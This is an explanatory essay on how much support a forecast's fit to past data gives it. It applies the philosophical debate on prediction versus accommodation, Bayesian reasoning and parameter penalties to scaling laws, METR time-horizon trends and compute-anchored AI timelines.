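# How much past fits should confirm forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines

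## What counts as a forecast success, and which AI forecasts are at issue?

Most AI forecasters fit a curve or a larger model to data on what AI systems could do in past years, or what they cost to build, and extend it into the future. They then treat the fit with past data as a reason to believe the forecast. The strength of that reason depends heavily on how they obtained the fit.

Suppose a forecaster's curve runs close to all ten yearly scores on some test. She may have drawn it with all ten scores in front of her, or she may have published it after the fifth year and the next five scores came in close to it. The finished chart would look the same either way. The curve published in year five could have missed the later scores, but one drawn in year ten had very little chance of missing, because she would have adjusted it until it fitted or thrown it away and tried another.

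### Prediction, accommodation and the degrees of novelty

Philosophers of science distinguish predictions from accommodations. A prediction is a result that a theory or model implies and that nobody used to build or adjust it. An accommodation is a result that somebody built or adjusted the theory to match. In ordinary speech, predictions are about the future, and the early philosophical literature used the word in roughly the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces how later writers loosened this requirement. Many now require use-novelty, which means that the theory's builder did not use the evidence to build the theory, whether or not it was already known. The stock example is a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had measured it decades before Einstein's general relativity, but on one reading of the history Einstein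 did not use it to construct the theory, so it counts as a prediction. Historians dispute that reading, as Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field*.

Accommodation is easy because of free parameters, which are numbers that a model leaves open and the forecaster sets from data. A straight line has two, its height and its slope. A polynomial with ten will pass exactly through any ten yearly scores, even random ones, so its perfect fit is uninformative. In practice, people use a simpler curve that misses most points slightly, because real measurements contain noise. A curve that also matches the noise is overfitted and does worse on new data.

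Cases range from plain accommodation to plain prediction. The forecaster knew the results in the fit and used them. She may also have known a result, such as an old test score, but left it out of the calculation. Other results are unknown to her but known to someone else, as when an outsider predicts a model's score after the company has measured it privately but before the company publishes it. Some results are unknown to everyone because nobody has trained the model yet.

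Outsiders can check whether a forecast came before the result by looking at its publication date. It is much harder for them to establish that a forecaster knew a number and did not use it, since she may have tailored the model to it without noticing. In doubtful cases, Douglas and Magnus sensibly suggest presuming accommodation, which they think still gives some support, and then asking how much.

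Many AI forecasts reach so far ahead that they have been tested against few results that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Forecasters therefore fall back on backtests, in which they fit the model to the earlier part of the past data and test it on the later part. With ten yearly scores, for example, they might fit a curve to the first five and test it on the last five. Any results kept out of the fit and used only for testing are called held-out data.

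That resembles publishing the curve in year five, and it is much better than fitting all ten points. But whoever runs the backtest in year ten has already seen all ten scores and has a fair idea which shape of curve will do well. If she tries a dozen shapes and reports the one that does best on the last five points, she has used those points to choose the curve, even though she left them out of the fit. The results in a backtest are therefore known but unused at best, and sometimes known and partly used.

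### Three kinds of AI forecast

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its training computation. The error in question is usually the training loss, the average error of a language model in predicting text, so lower is better. A widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

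L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the training loss. N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the language model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A and a determine how much loss a finite model size adds and how fast that added loss shrinks as N grows; B and b do the same for a finite amount of training data. The word "parameter" has two meanings here. A language model may have 70 billion parameters, while the scaling law has five free ones: E, A, B, a and b. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted those five to more than 400 training runs, and researchers still fit the same five, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

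In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and refitted the law, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these values give a loss of about 1.97, the sum of E (1.817), the size term (0.081) and the data term (0.075). Each doubling of the model's size would cut the size term by about 21%, so the first would reduce it to 0.064. Developers use such a law to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, and to decide how to split a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data.

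A free parameter in the same formula can absorb a systematic error in the data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately multiplied every model size in the data by the same wrong factor and fitted the law again. For moderate factors, A shifted to compensate, the exponent a stayed about the same, and the new curve fitted about as well as the old, but the recommended ratio of training data to model size changed. So the law can fit closely even when model sizes are systematically miscounted and its advice about what to build changes as a result. Held-out points are a weaker check if they also guided the choice of method. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a fitting procedure robust to outliers was important for doing well on held-out points, which suggests that those points had some influence on the choice of procedure.

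Capability forecasts extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do, rather than of their error in predicting text. The leading measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do most of a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success against the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

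That figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI system works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every task of that length.

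Forecasters plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, fit a growth curve, and extend it to the date when the horizon reaches, say, a month of human work. METR fits an exponential, which has a constant doubling time. Each point is itself the output of a fit, so the forecast depends on two layers of fitting. Time is a proxy for the things that drive progress (computation, money, better algorithms), so the curve doesn't show what would happen if one of them slowed down.

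The compute-anchored timeline tries to deal with those causes directly by estimating how much computation a given AI ability needs and when that much will be available. The main example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually known as "biological anchors", on transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the underlying question as what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford to do it. Cotra gives a range of estimates for the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, assigns each a probability, and lowers the requirement year by year as algorithms improve. She also projects the price of computation and the most that anyone would spend on a single training run. The chance that such training is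 feasible in a given year is the chance that the requirement has fallen below the amount of computation that this spending would buy. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread her confidence over several estimates of the requirement and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

Some invented figures show how heavily the forecast depends on the requirement. Suppose the requirement is a thousand times the compute used in today's largest training run, and that cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together halve the gap every year. A factor of a thousand is about ten halvings, so the forecast is ten years. If the requirement is instead a million times the compute of today's largest run, the forecast becomes twenty years, even though the trends are the same. A forecaster could be right about chip prices, budgets and algorithms for a decade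 and still have no evidence about which requirement is correct. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which presents a later model built on Cotra's, describes the requirement as the most subjective of the three factors in her core model.

So the conclusion gets further from the fitted data as we move from scaling laws to time horizons to compute-anchored timelines. A scaling law uses the loss of small models to predict the loss of a larger one. A time-horizon forecast can also predict the same quantity it was fitted to, but people usually want to know when AI will do a programmer's or a researcher's job. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, need little background knowledge of a particular workplace, and come mainly from software-related fields. A compute-anchored timeline uses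 prices, budgets and algorithmic gains to predict the arrival of a kind of system that nobody had observed when the fitting was done, and the prediction depends on a compute requirement that nobody had measured. Douglas and Magnus distinguish between inferring a pattern from noisy data and inferring a theory that explains the pattern. Fitting a scaling law is mostly a matter of finding the pattern. A compute-anchored timeline also requires a theory of what it takes to produce human-level ability, and a fit to past prices does not test that theory.

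### How much a success supports a claim

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic for weighing a success. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival, either before the evidence (prior odds) or after it (posterior odds). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version for any pair of rival hypotheses.

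Suppose some measure of AI capability has doubled every year, and a forecaster predicts that it will keep doubling for five more years. Her critic predicts that growth is about to stop. A reader starts with odds of 1:2 that the forecaster, rather than the critic, is right. The next year's score matches her forecast, a result that had a probability of 0.8 if she was right and 0.2 if the critic was. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 2:1. If those were the only two possibilities, the reader's probability that she is right has risen from one third to two thirds, a large change for a single data point.

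But suppose a colleague claims that the doubling will last two more years and then stop. His claim also gave next year's score a probability of 0.8, so the likelihood ratio between him and the forecaster is 1, and the score does not change the odds between them. She can fairly say that her forecast came true, and this counts against the critic who expected an immediate stop. But it is no evidence that growth will continue into a third year, which may be all the reader wanted to know.

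A success supports a claim only to the extent that rival claims made that success less likely. Rivals like the colleague's are easy to find in AI forecasting, because curves that diverge later can look alike early on; METR notes that the left side of a levelling-off curve looks like an exponential. Nobody has a full list of the rivals, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that evidence can all but eliminate every competitor anyone has formulated, and a hypothesis no one has thought of may still do better on the same evidence.

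Bayes' rule has no term for when anyone learned the evidence or whether the forecaster used it. It therefore seems that ten points on a curve should count the same whether she drew the curve in year five or in year ten. Predictivists disagree, because they hold that evidence confirms a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. Philosophers have argued about this view since the nineteenth century.

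## Does a correct prediction confirm a theory more than a fit to known facts?

Scientists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries disagreed about whether to believe theories about things nobody could see, such as waves in an invisible ether, just because they explained what people could see. Critics complained that a clever theorist can always adjust such a theory until it fits. William Whewell, an English philosopher of science, argued in 1840 that some theories also correctly predict facts of a different kind from those they were devised to explain. He thought these theories had to be true, because no accident could produce such "an extraordinary coincidence". John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that successful predictions might impress "the ignorant vulgar", but that scientific thinkers should not give them much weight. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) traces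 the modern debate back to this exchange.

Whewell claimed too much, since false theories sometimes predict surprising facts. Suppose we weaken his claim from certainty to strong support. A surprising fact is one that the rival theories made improbable, so its likelihood ratio is high. But the ratio is just as high if everyone has known the fact for fifty years. So Whewell's argument gives us a reason to prefer surprising facts to unsurprising ones, but not yet to prefer new facts to old ones.

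In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and tried to explain why people mistakenly believe in it. People who propose a theory before the data arrive usually have some other reason for proposing it, whereas someone who fits a theory to the data may have no reason except the fit. Theories that predicted the data therefore do tend to have better support, but the extra support comes from the other reason.

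Suppose two theories fit the same results equally well, and the results favour each over its rivals by a likelihood ratio of 20. One has a good physical argument for it and starts with odds of 1:3. The other is a wild guess and starts with odds of 1:99. The results raise the first to odds of 20:3, or about 87%, and the second to 20:99, or about 17%. If the first theory was proposed before the data and the second after, an onlooker who noticed only the timing might think it explained the whole difference, which actually comes from the starting odds. Peter Achinstein later made a similar argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, and pointed to other factors, such as the procedure that produced the evidence.

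Keynes added that if a hypothesis is a mere guess, it gains nothing from having come before the data. That is right if we know it was a guess. Usually we don't, and a run of successful predictions may be our best evidence that somebody wasn't guessing. Most later arguments that prediction confirms a theory more depend on this possibility, which Keynes's argument leaves out.

### Does evidence used to build a theory support it?

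Some philosophers went much further than Whewell and held that only predictions count. Karl Popper came to this view while trying to separate science from pseudoscience. He thought that the followers of Freud and of Marx's theory of history could explain any outcome because they adjusted their explanations afterwards. In his view, a scientific theory must risk refutation by implying something that could turn out to be false. But he thought that even passing such a test could not make a theory probable, because no evidence could, and that we should accept the surviving theories only tentatively.

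Imre Lakatos developed Popper's idea into a way of judging whole research programmes. A programme has a core of claims that its supporters keep and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust to account for contrary results. Lakatos accepted these adjustments if each new version also predicted some new and unexpected fact. He considered a programme pseudoscientific if its changes only accommodated facts already known.

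In the 1980s the philosopher Ronald Giere argued that accommodated evidence does not support a hypothesis. If a scientist built the known facts into her hypothesis, he wrote, "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view the null support thesis.

Colin Howson used an urn example to refute the claim that data can't support a hypothesis built from them. The urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket many times, putting it back each time, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in her draws. Say 600 of 1,000 draws were black and she proposes a share between 57% and 63%. She took her hypothesis straight from the data, and the data still support it very well. If the true share were 50%, the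 chance of drawing 600 or more black tickets would be less than one in a billion.

Giere conflated the method in the example with the particular hypothesis it produced. The method was bound to produce a hypothesis that fitted the draws, whatever they were. But this particular hypothesis could easily have been false, and if it had been, draws like these would have been unlikely. The example also assumes, and nobody disputes, that every draw has the same chance of being black. We can use the draws to estimate that chance, but they give much less support to the assumption itself, a distinction that John Worrall later developed into a theory of accommodation.

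Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that the null support thesis also has absurd consequences. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted a long list of results, and its supporters then modify it to fit one more while still fitting all the others. Because they designed the modified theory to fit all of those results, it has no support on Giere's view, while the worse theory it replaced keeps all of its support.

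Lakatos at first required a novel fact to be one that earlier knowledge made improbable or ruled out. Mercury was a problem for this definition, because the drift in its orbit had long been known, yet physicists count it as some of the best early evidence for general relativity. Cases like this led philosophers to require use-novelty instead, meaning that the fact was not used to build the theory. This change makes sense. Suppose a theorist has never heard of a result that another scientist discovered last month and is about to publish. It would be very odd if the theory's support depended on which of them published first.

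But use-novelty seems to make the support for a theory depend on what its author was thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions don't seem to bear on whether the theory is true. We can avoid the question in Mercury's case. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to produce the right amount of drift, and the rival theory, Newton's, gave the wrong amount. Those two facts make the likelihood ratio high whether or not Einstein had Mercury in mind.

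### Ninety-nine coin tosses

The best-known argument for predictivism is a thought experiment in Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). Someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence of heads and tails. A woman who recorded the tosses reads back the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In a second version, a man writes down his predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one. His first 99 predictions are correct and, like the woman, he predicts heads for the 100th.

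The woman and the man have made the same 100 statements about the tosses, and the first 99 have turned out correct. But the people Maher asked thought her last call had a probability of about one half of being correct, and his a probability close to one. They reasoned that she was probably guessing about the last toss, and that he must have some way of knowing.

Bayes' rule agrees with them. Suppose we think beforehand that there is one chance in a million that a given person has a method of calling coin tosses that is always right, and that everybody else is guessing. A person with the method would get 99 calls right for certain. A guesser would do so with probability (1/2)^99, which is about 1.6 × 10^-30. So after the man's 99 successes, the odds that he has the method are:

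(1 / 999,999) × (1 / (1/2)^99) ≈ 6 × 10^23 to 1

The woman would have read back the 99 results correctly whether or not she had a method. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the odds that she has a method stay at one in a million, and the chance that her last call is right is 0.5000005. The difference between her and the man becomes large well before 99 tosses. After 20 correct calls in advance, the odds that he has a method are about even, and after 30 they are more than a thousand to one.

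We can treat the time when someone learned the evidence as further evidence, as Herbert Simon noted in 1955. This answers the worry that Bayes' rule has no term for that timing. The tosses are the same in both versions of the example, but in one we also learn that someone called them in advance, which is a remarkable fact about him.

Maher thinks something similar happened with Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. Chemists had little respect for people who looked for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, somebody asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Mendeleev's 1871 table covered 62 elements, and he described in detail three unknown elements that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until others found gallium and then scandium, which matched two of his descriptions. After that, they expected the third to be found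 too. Maher argues that going from 62 known elements to 64 can't explain such a large change of mind, and that chemists had learned that looking for patterns worked.

The effect depends on our not knowing how the man makes his predictions. If we already knew that he was guessing, we would put his 99 successes down to luck, and his last prediction would still have a one-half chance of being right. Maher also describes a case in which successful prediction is a bad sign. The experimenter secretly makes all the tosses beforehand and asks for predictions only if the 100th toss was tails. Anyone who then predicts heads for that toss is certain to be wrong, however many of the others they got right. Maher's proof relies on assumptions that rule out such cases, and he argues that ordinary science usually satisfies them.

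Marc Lange changed one detail of the example by making the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. It then hardly matters whether someone predicted the tosses or reported them afterward, because we expect the alternation to continue in either case.

The reason is that we can see the pattern for ourselves. Suppose some hidden mechanism might be controlling the coin. If it could produce any of the 2^100 possible sequences equally easily, then 99 irregular tosses leave two possible sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails, and we have learned nothing about the last toss. A mechanism that makes the coin alternate is much simpler, and we would have given it some small chance before seeing any tosses. Even if that chance was only one in a billion, 99 alternating tosses make this mechanism overwhelmingly probable, even if nobody predicted them.

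Lange argues that an irregular list of results looks like an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unconnected claims. Evidence for one such claim doesn't support the others, just as learning that the sun contains helium gives us no reason to believe that 17 is prime. We infer from the man's success that something does connect the results on his list, although we can't see what. Much the same applies to a forecaster who fits a curve to ten yearly scores. If the scores lie close to a simple doubling curve, anyone can see the pattern, so it matters less that she drew the curve afterwards.

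In a related objection, Syrjänen argues that coin examples leave out information scientists normally have. We know nothing about how the man makes his calls, whereas scientists publish their theories and evidence. Syrjänen imagines two researchers who propose that a certain geological event makes an earthquake more likely. One starts from established geology, makes the prediction, and then finds that records from around the world match it. The other starts from the records and then finds the geological explanation. They end up with the same simple theory, records and geology, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust one researcher more than the other.

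That seems right for theories whose reasoning is fully public, but it is less convincing when part of the reasoning is hidden. A forecaster who publishes her data and her formula is like the earthquake researchers. If she publishes only a date and says that it reflects her overall judgement, she is much closer to the man with the coin, and we have to judge her forecast mostly by her record.

### What a successful prediction may be a sign of

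The coin argument shows only that prediction can be a sign of something else that matters, in this case a reliable method. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism. Strong predictivism is the view that prediction matters in itself, so a predicted result would support a theory more than an already known one even if everything else about the case were the same.

Few people now defend the strong view. It conflicts with the principle that we should use all the evidence we have, since a researcher could apparently improve her theory's standing by not looking at some of the data while building it. Dellsén adds that no established account of what justifies a belief gives any role to how someone came up with a hypothesis. The weak view avoids these problems, but its defenders have to say what prediction is a sign of, and they have given several answers besides Maher's and Lange's.

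Peter Lipton argues that a correct prediction confirms a theory more than a fit to known facts because a theorist who doesn't yet know the result can't fudge the theory to produce it. A theorist who already knows the result may force the theory to fit, even if that makes the theory worse. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances get heavier when they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

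The obvious objection is that we can check the theory itself for a fudge, since anyone can see the problem with negative weight. Lipton replies that scientists are imperfect judges of this, especially in their own work, so it helps to know whether a theorist had the chance to fudge. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober make a similar but more precise argument about overfitting. In both arguments, the value of a prediction depends on how hard the fault is to find by inspection.

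A theory implies a result as a matter of logic, and nothing causes it to do so. Roger White therefore rejects the common argument that if nobody designed a theory to fit a result, only the theory's truth could explain the fit. We can sensibly ask instead how the theorist came to choose a theory that implies the result. She may have designed it that way, or her way of choosing theories may be good at finding the truth. White compares her to an archer. An arrow in the bullseye is evidence of good aim, unless somebody painted the target around it afterwards.

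This is close to Maher's argument, but White thinks it establishes a strong form of predictivism, because even a scientist who knew all the available evidence would not know exactly how reliable our instruments and standards of evidence are. She would still learn something about them from a successful prediction. That may be true, but the prediction is still valuable as a sign of reliability, so Dellsén reasonably lists White among the weak predictivists.

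Eric Barnes argues that confirmation depends on a scientist's basis for publicly endorsing a theory, not on how she constructed it. Suppose Peter and Alex both say that a theory is 80% likely to be true. Alex says so partly because he has seen a result that the theory implies. Peter hasn't relied on that result, so he must have stronger other grounds to be equally confident. When the result turns out as the theory implies, it supports both the theory and the background beliefs that made Peter so confident.

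These background beliefs are roughly what Keynes meant by other reasons for proposing a theory. Keynes took them to show that prediction adds nothing. Barnes points out that we often can't see another person's reasons or judge how good they are, and that a successful prediction is evidence that they were good. On his account, prediction also comes in degrees. A scientist who stakes her reputation on a result predicts it more strongly than one who mentions it as a possibility, and her success is stronger evidence that her reasons were good.

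### When accommodation has the advantage

All of these arguments assume that the data are accurate. Dellsén drops that assumption and finds an advantage for accommodation. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. A scientist who has no hypothesis yet has no such motive, and can later get a good fit honestly by adjusting the hypothesis. So, other things being equal, we should trust accommodated data a little more.

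Some scientists do falsify data. Dellsén cites a review of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. The best-known suspected case is Gregor Mendel's. His laws of heredity implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by three to one in the second generation, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher examined Mendel's data in 1936 and concluded that somebody had falsified most of it to match what Mendel expected, though he suspected an assistant.

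To work out what this does to the hypothesis, Dellsén uses a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, which Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965:

new P(H) = P(H if D is accurate) × P(D is accurate) + P(H if D is not accurate) × P(D is not accurate)

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.2 if they aren't. If we are 98% sure that the data it was built to fit are accurate, the hypothesis gets a probability of 0.788. If we are only 90% sure that the data it predicted are accurate, it gets 0.74. These figures are invented, and the difference is modest even with one predicted result in ten being wrong.

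The argument is sound, but it applies mainly when the person who makes the prediction also collects the data. Dellsén accepts that it has little force when you gathered the data yourself, or when other researchers could easily check them. It is also much weaker when someone with no stake in the forecast does the measuring. Accommodators can have a motive to bias the data too. For example, someone who already believes in steady doubling has a motive to leave out an awkward data point before she fits her curve. Dellsén thinks that in most real cases prediction and accommodation each have some advantage, and that there is no obvious way to tell which is larger.

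Syrjänen goes further and argues that novelty gives no general or important advantage. His reasons are that people can often deal with the problems of accommodation in better ways, such as collecting more data and reporting their methods openly, and that correct predictions are a less reliable guide to the truth than Whewell thought.

He discusses the nineteenth-century theory that decaying matter gives off something that travels through the air and causes disease. Supporters of the theory derived a law relating cholera deaths to elevation. Researchers tested the law on new data from London districts and other cities, and it held each time. But cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and none of the theory's core claims survives in modern medicine. If low ground also had dirtier water, then the true theory made the same pattern likely, and the law's success did not favor either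 theory over the other.

Syrjänen also argues that we should expect some false theories to succeed, because so many scientists have been making predictions for so long. In Maher's coin example, if a million people each guess 20 tosses, about one of them should get all 20 right by luck. Somebody who hears only about that person will be much too impressed. The number of guessers hardly matters with 99 tosses, since no realistic number would produce a perfect score by luck, but few real theories have a record as strong as 99 correct guesses.

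Syrjänen still sees a role for prediction. He wants to judge theories by how accurate, specific and wide-ranging their implications about the world are, regardless of which results the theorists used to build them.

### How scientists judge

Philosophers often appeal to how scientists treat predictions, but the historical record is mixed. Stephen Brush studied several episodes, including the bending of starlight by the sun and the revival of the big bang theory, and found that scientists gave no extra weight to results predicted in advance. He found that they did in the case of Mendeleev's periodic table, although Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute this. We also can't learn much about scientists in general from a handful of famous cases.

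Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. He asked them which is better evidence for a theory: new phenomena that it correctly predicts, known phenomena that it explains, or neither.

| | New phenomena | Count the same | Known phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
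| Natural scientists | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
| Social scientists | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| Philosophers of science | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |

In Schindler's survey, natural scientists who see a difference between predicting new facts and fitting known ones mostly favour prediction, while social scientists are much more divided. Schindler suggests that social scientists may be more divided because reliable predictions about societies are so hard to make. He also says that a small majority of the natural scientists accept predictivism, but this slightly overstates the evidence. A sample of 214 has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, and he found respondents through mailing lists, social media and heads of department, so people interested in such questions may have been more likely to answer.

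The wording also limits the result, because the question contrasts new phenomena with known ones without specifying whether the theorist used the known ones to build the theory. Mercury's orbit would count as a known phenomenon, so the survey doesn't show what scientists think about use-novelty, the subject most philosophers now argue about. In a separate question, most people in each group said that hypotheses introduced to rescue a theory are acceptable under certain circumstances, and only about a fifth to a quarter said that nobody should ever use them. That fits badly with the idea that accommodation is worthless.

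Hardly any philosophers still hold that a theory gains no support from facts it was built to fit, and few hold that prediction is better in itself. Even Robin Collins, who wrote a paper against the value of prediction, accepts that finding out that a theory predicted its data can give us an additional reason to believe it, because we learn something about the theory. White calls this weaker view "not controversial". Philosophers still disagree about how often we can learn something from a prediction that we couldn't learn by examining the theory and the data directly. Whether we can depends on how much freedom the theorist had to make the theory fit.

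## How much support is lost when a model is adjusted to the data?

The easiest way to make a theory fit is to set its free parameters from the data. John Worrall, who has studied what such a fit supports, divides a theory into a core claim and more specific claims that fill in the numbers the core leaves open. His usual example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is the theory that light is a wave. The theory doesn't imply the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light, but a physicist can find it by shining the lamp through two narrow slits and measuring the bright and dark bands on a screen behind them.

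Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is a metre away, and the bright bands are 1.18 mm apart. If light is a wave, then:

wavelength = slit separation × band spacing / distance to screen = 0.5 × 1.18 / 1,000 = 0.00059 mm

The physicist now has a more specific theory, that light is a wave and sodium light has a wavelength of 0.00059 mm. This theory matches the spacing of the bands exactly, because she calculated the wavelength from that spacing. If the spacing had been different, she would have calculated a different wavelength and kept the wave theory. So in Worrall's view, the measurement gives the wave theory no support, and it supports the specific theory only if the wave theory has independent support. He calls this kind of support conditional confirmation.

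She can then use the wavelength to predict that if she shines the lamp through a single slit 0.1 mm wide, the first dark band will appear 5.9 mm from the centre of the pattern. She has no number left to adjust, so if the band is there, it unconditionally supports both her wavelength and the wave theory.

Sometimes a core implies a result without any fitted numbers. Planets occasionally seem to reverse direction in the sky. If the Earth and the planets all orbit the sun, as Copernicus held, a planet must seem to reverse whenever it overtakes the Earth or the Earth overtakes it. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a smaller circle to each planet's path and adjust it until it produced the reversals. The reversals therefore support Copernicus's core unconditionally and Ptolemy's only conditionally.

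Worrall's account also answers Leplin's complaint that a theory's support shouldn't depend on its author's thoughts. For Worrall, what matters is whether anyone would need a result to fix the theory's parameters, regardless of whether the author used it. We can settle whether the result is needed by examining the theory.

A compute-anchored timeline model uses past chip prices to set one of its parameters. A good fit to those prices supports the forecast date only if we have some other reason to accept the model's core, the assumed link between computation and ability.

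Fitted data can still support a core. A straight line always passes through two points, so two points are no evidence that a trend is straight. But ten points lying close to a line are good evidence, even though the forecaster used all ten to draw it. Worrall explains that she needed only some of the points to fix the line, and the rest confirmed it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, object that splitting the data this way throws away information, since all ten points help to locate the line and bear on whether the trend is straight. They are right, and Bayes' rule lets us use all ten points for both purposes at once.

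### The cost of an open slope

To apply Bayes' rule to a theory with a free parameter, we need to know how probable the theory makes the evidence. But each value of the parameter gives a different version of the theory, and each version makes the evidence more or less probable. The answer is to take an average over the versions, weighted by how plausible each one was before the data came in:

P(evidence if T) = P(evidence if T1) × P(T1 if T) + P(evidence if T2) × P(T2 if T) + ...

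Steele and Werndl compare a family of straight lines with a family of curves. Each family has two free parameters that can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives it sixteen versions. The same data that pick out the best line and the best curve can also favour one whole family over the other. This happens if one family fits better on average, or if its best-fitting versions were more plausible to begin with.

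Now suppose the slope of a trend can take any value. One theorist says that the slope is exactly 1.0. Her rival says only that the trend is a straight line, and regards every slope between 0 and 2 as equally plausible. The data give a best estimate of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The likelihood of any other slope b then falls away from the best one in a bell curve:

likelihood of b = best likelihood × exp(−(b − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.1²))

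The area under this curve is the best likelihood times 0.1 × √(2π), or 0.1 × 2.507. To get the rival's average, we divide by the width of his range, which is 2:

average likelihood = best likelihood × 0.1 × 2.507 / 2 ≈ 0.125 × best likelihood

The theorist who said 1.0 gets the full maximum likelihood, while her rival gets the average across all versions of his theory. His best version fits exactly as well as hers, but most of the others fit badly and lower his average, so the data favour her by about 8 to 1. This is the Bayesian penalty for flexibility. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, give a general reason for a penalty of this kind: a model can fit well because of properties that have nothing to do with how close it is to the truth.

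She also took a risk. If she had predicted 1.2, she would have missed by two standard deviations, her likelihood would have been 0.135 times the maximum, and the data would have favoured her by only 1.08 to 1. If she had predicted 1.3, the data would have favoured her rival by about 11 to 1.

The size of the penalty depends on the range of slopes that the rival thought plausible. If he had considered only a range of 0.5, she would have gained 2 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, and with a range of 20 she would have gained 80 to 1. We can't use the data to choose the range, because the range is supposed to describe what was plausible before anyone saw the data. Forecasters who have already seen the slope can easily persuade themselves that they would never have considered anything very different, which removes most of their penalty.

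Suppose the rival looks at the data and then claims that the slope is 1.0. His new claim has as high a likelihood as hers, but it was only one of many versions of his theory, so it had only a small share of the theory's prior probability. Colin Howson uses this point to explain why predicted evidence seems to count for more. The penalty now appears in the prior odds instead of the likelihood ratio, and we shouldn't count it twice.

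This calculation doesn't depend on when the theory was proposed. If a physical argument requires a slope of 1.0, the data support the theory 8 to 1 whether someone finds the argument in year five or year ten. If the only reason to choose 1.0 is that it fits the data, the theory is the flexible one with its slope set to the best-fitting value. An early publication date helps only by ruling out that the slope was chosen to fit the data.

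Hardly anyone in AI forecasting has a theory that fixes the rate of progress. A forecaster who expects steady doubling estimates the doubling time from past results, and so does a critic who expects the doubling to slow down. Both views lose some support for leaving the rate open, but if the forecaster and the critic started with similar ranges for it, the losses roughly cancel when the views are compared. The comparison then depends on how well each view fits the data and how many other parameters it requires.

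### Akaike's score

The Bayesian average is awkward to use because people disagree about the starting range. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a result that avoids the problem by estimating how accurately a model will predict new data instead of how probable it is. His score is:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of free parameters

The logarithm is the natural one, and a higher score is better. The subtraction corrects for choosing the best-fitting version by looking at the data. On average, an unnecessary parameter improves the fit to the old data by about half a point, because it can match some of the noise. It also worsens the fit to new data by about half a point, because the noise there is different. Subtracting one point per parameter accounts for both effects.

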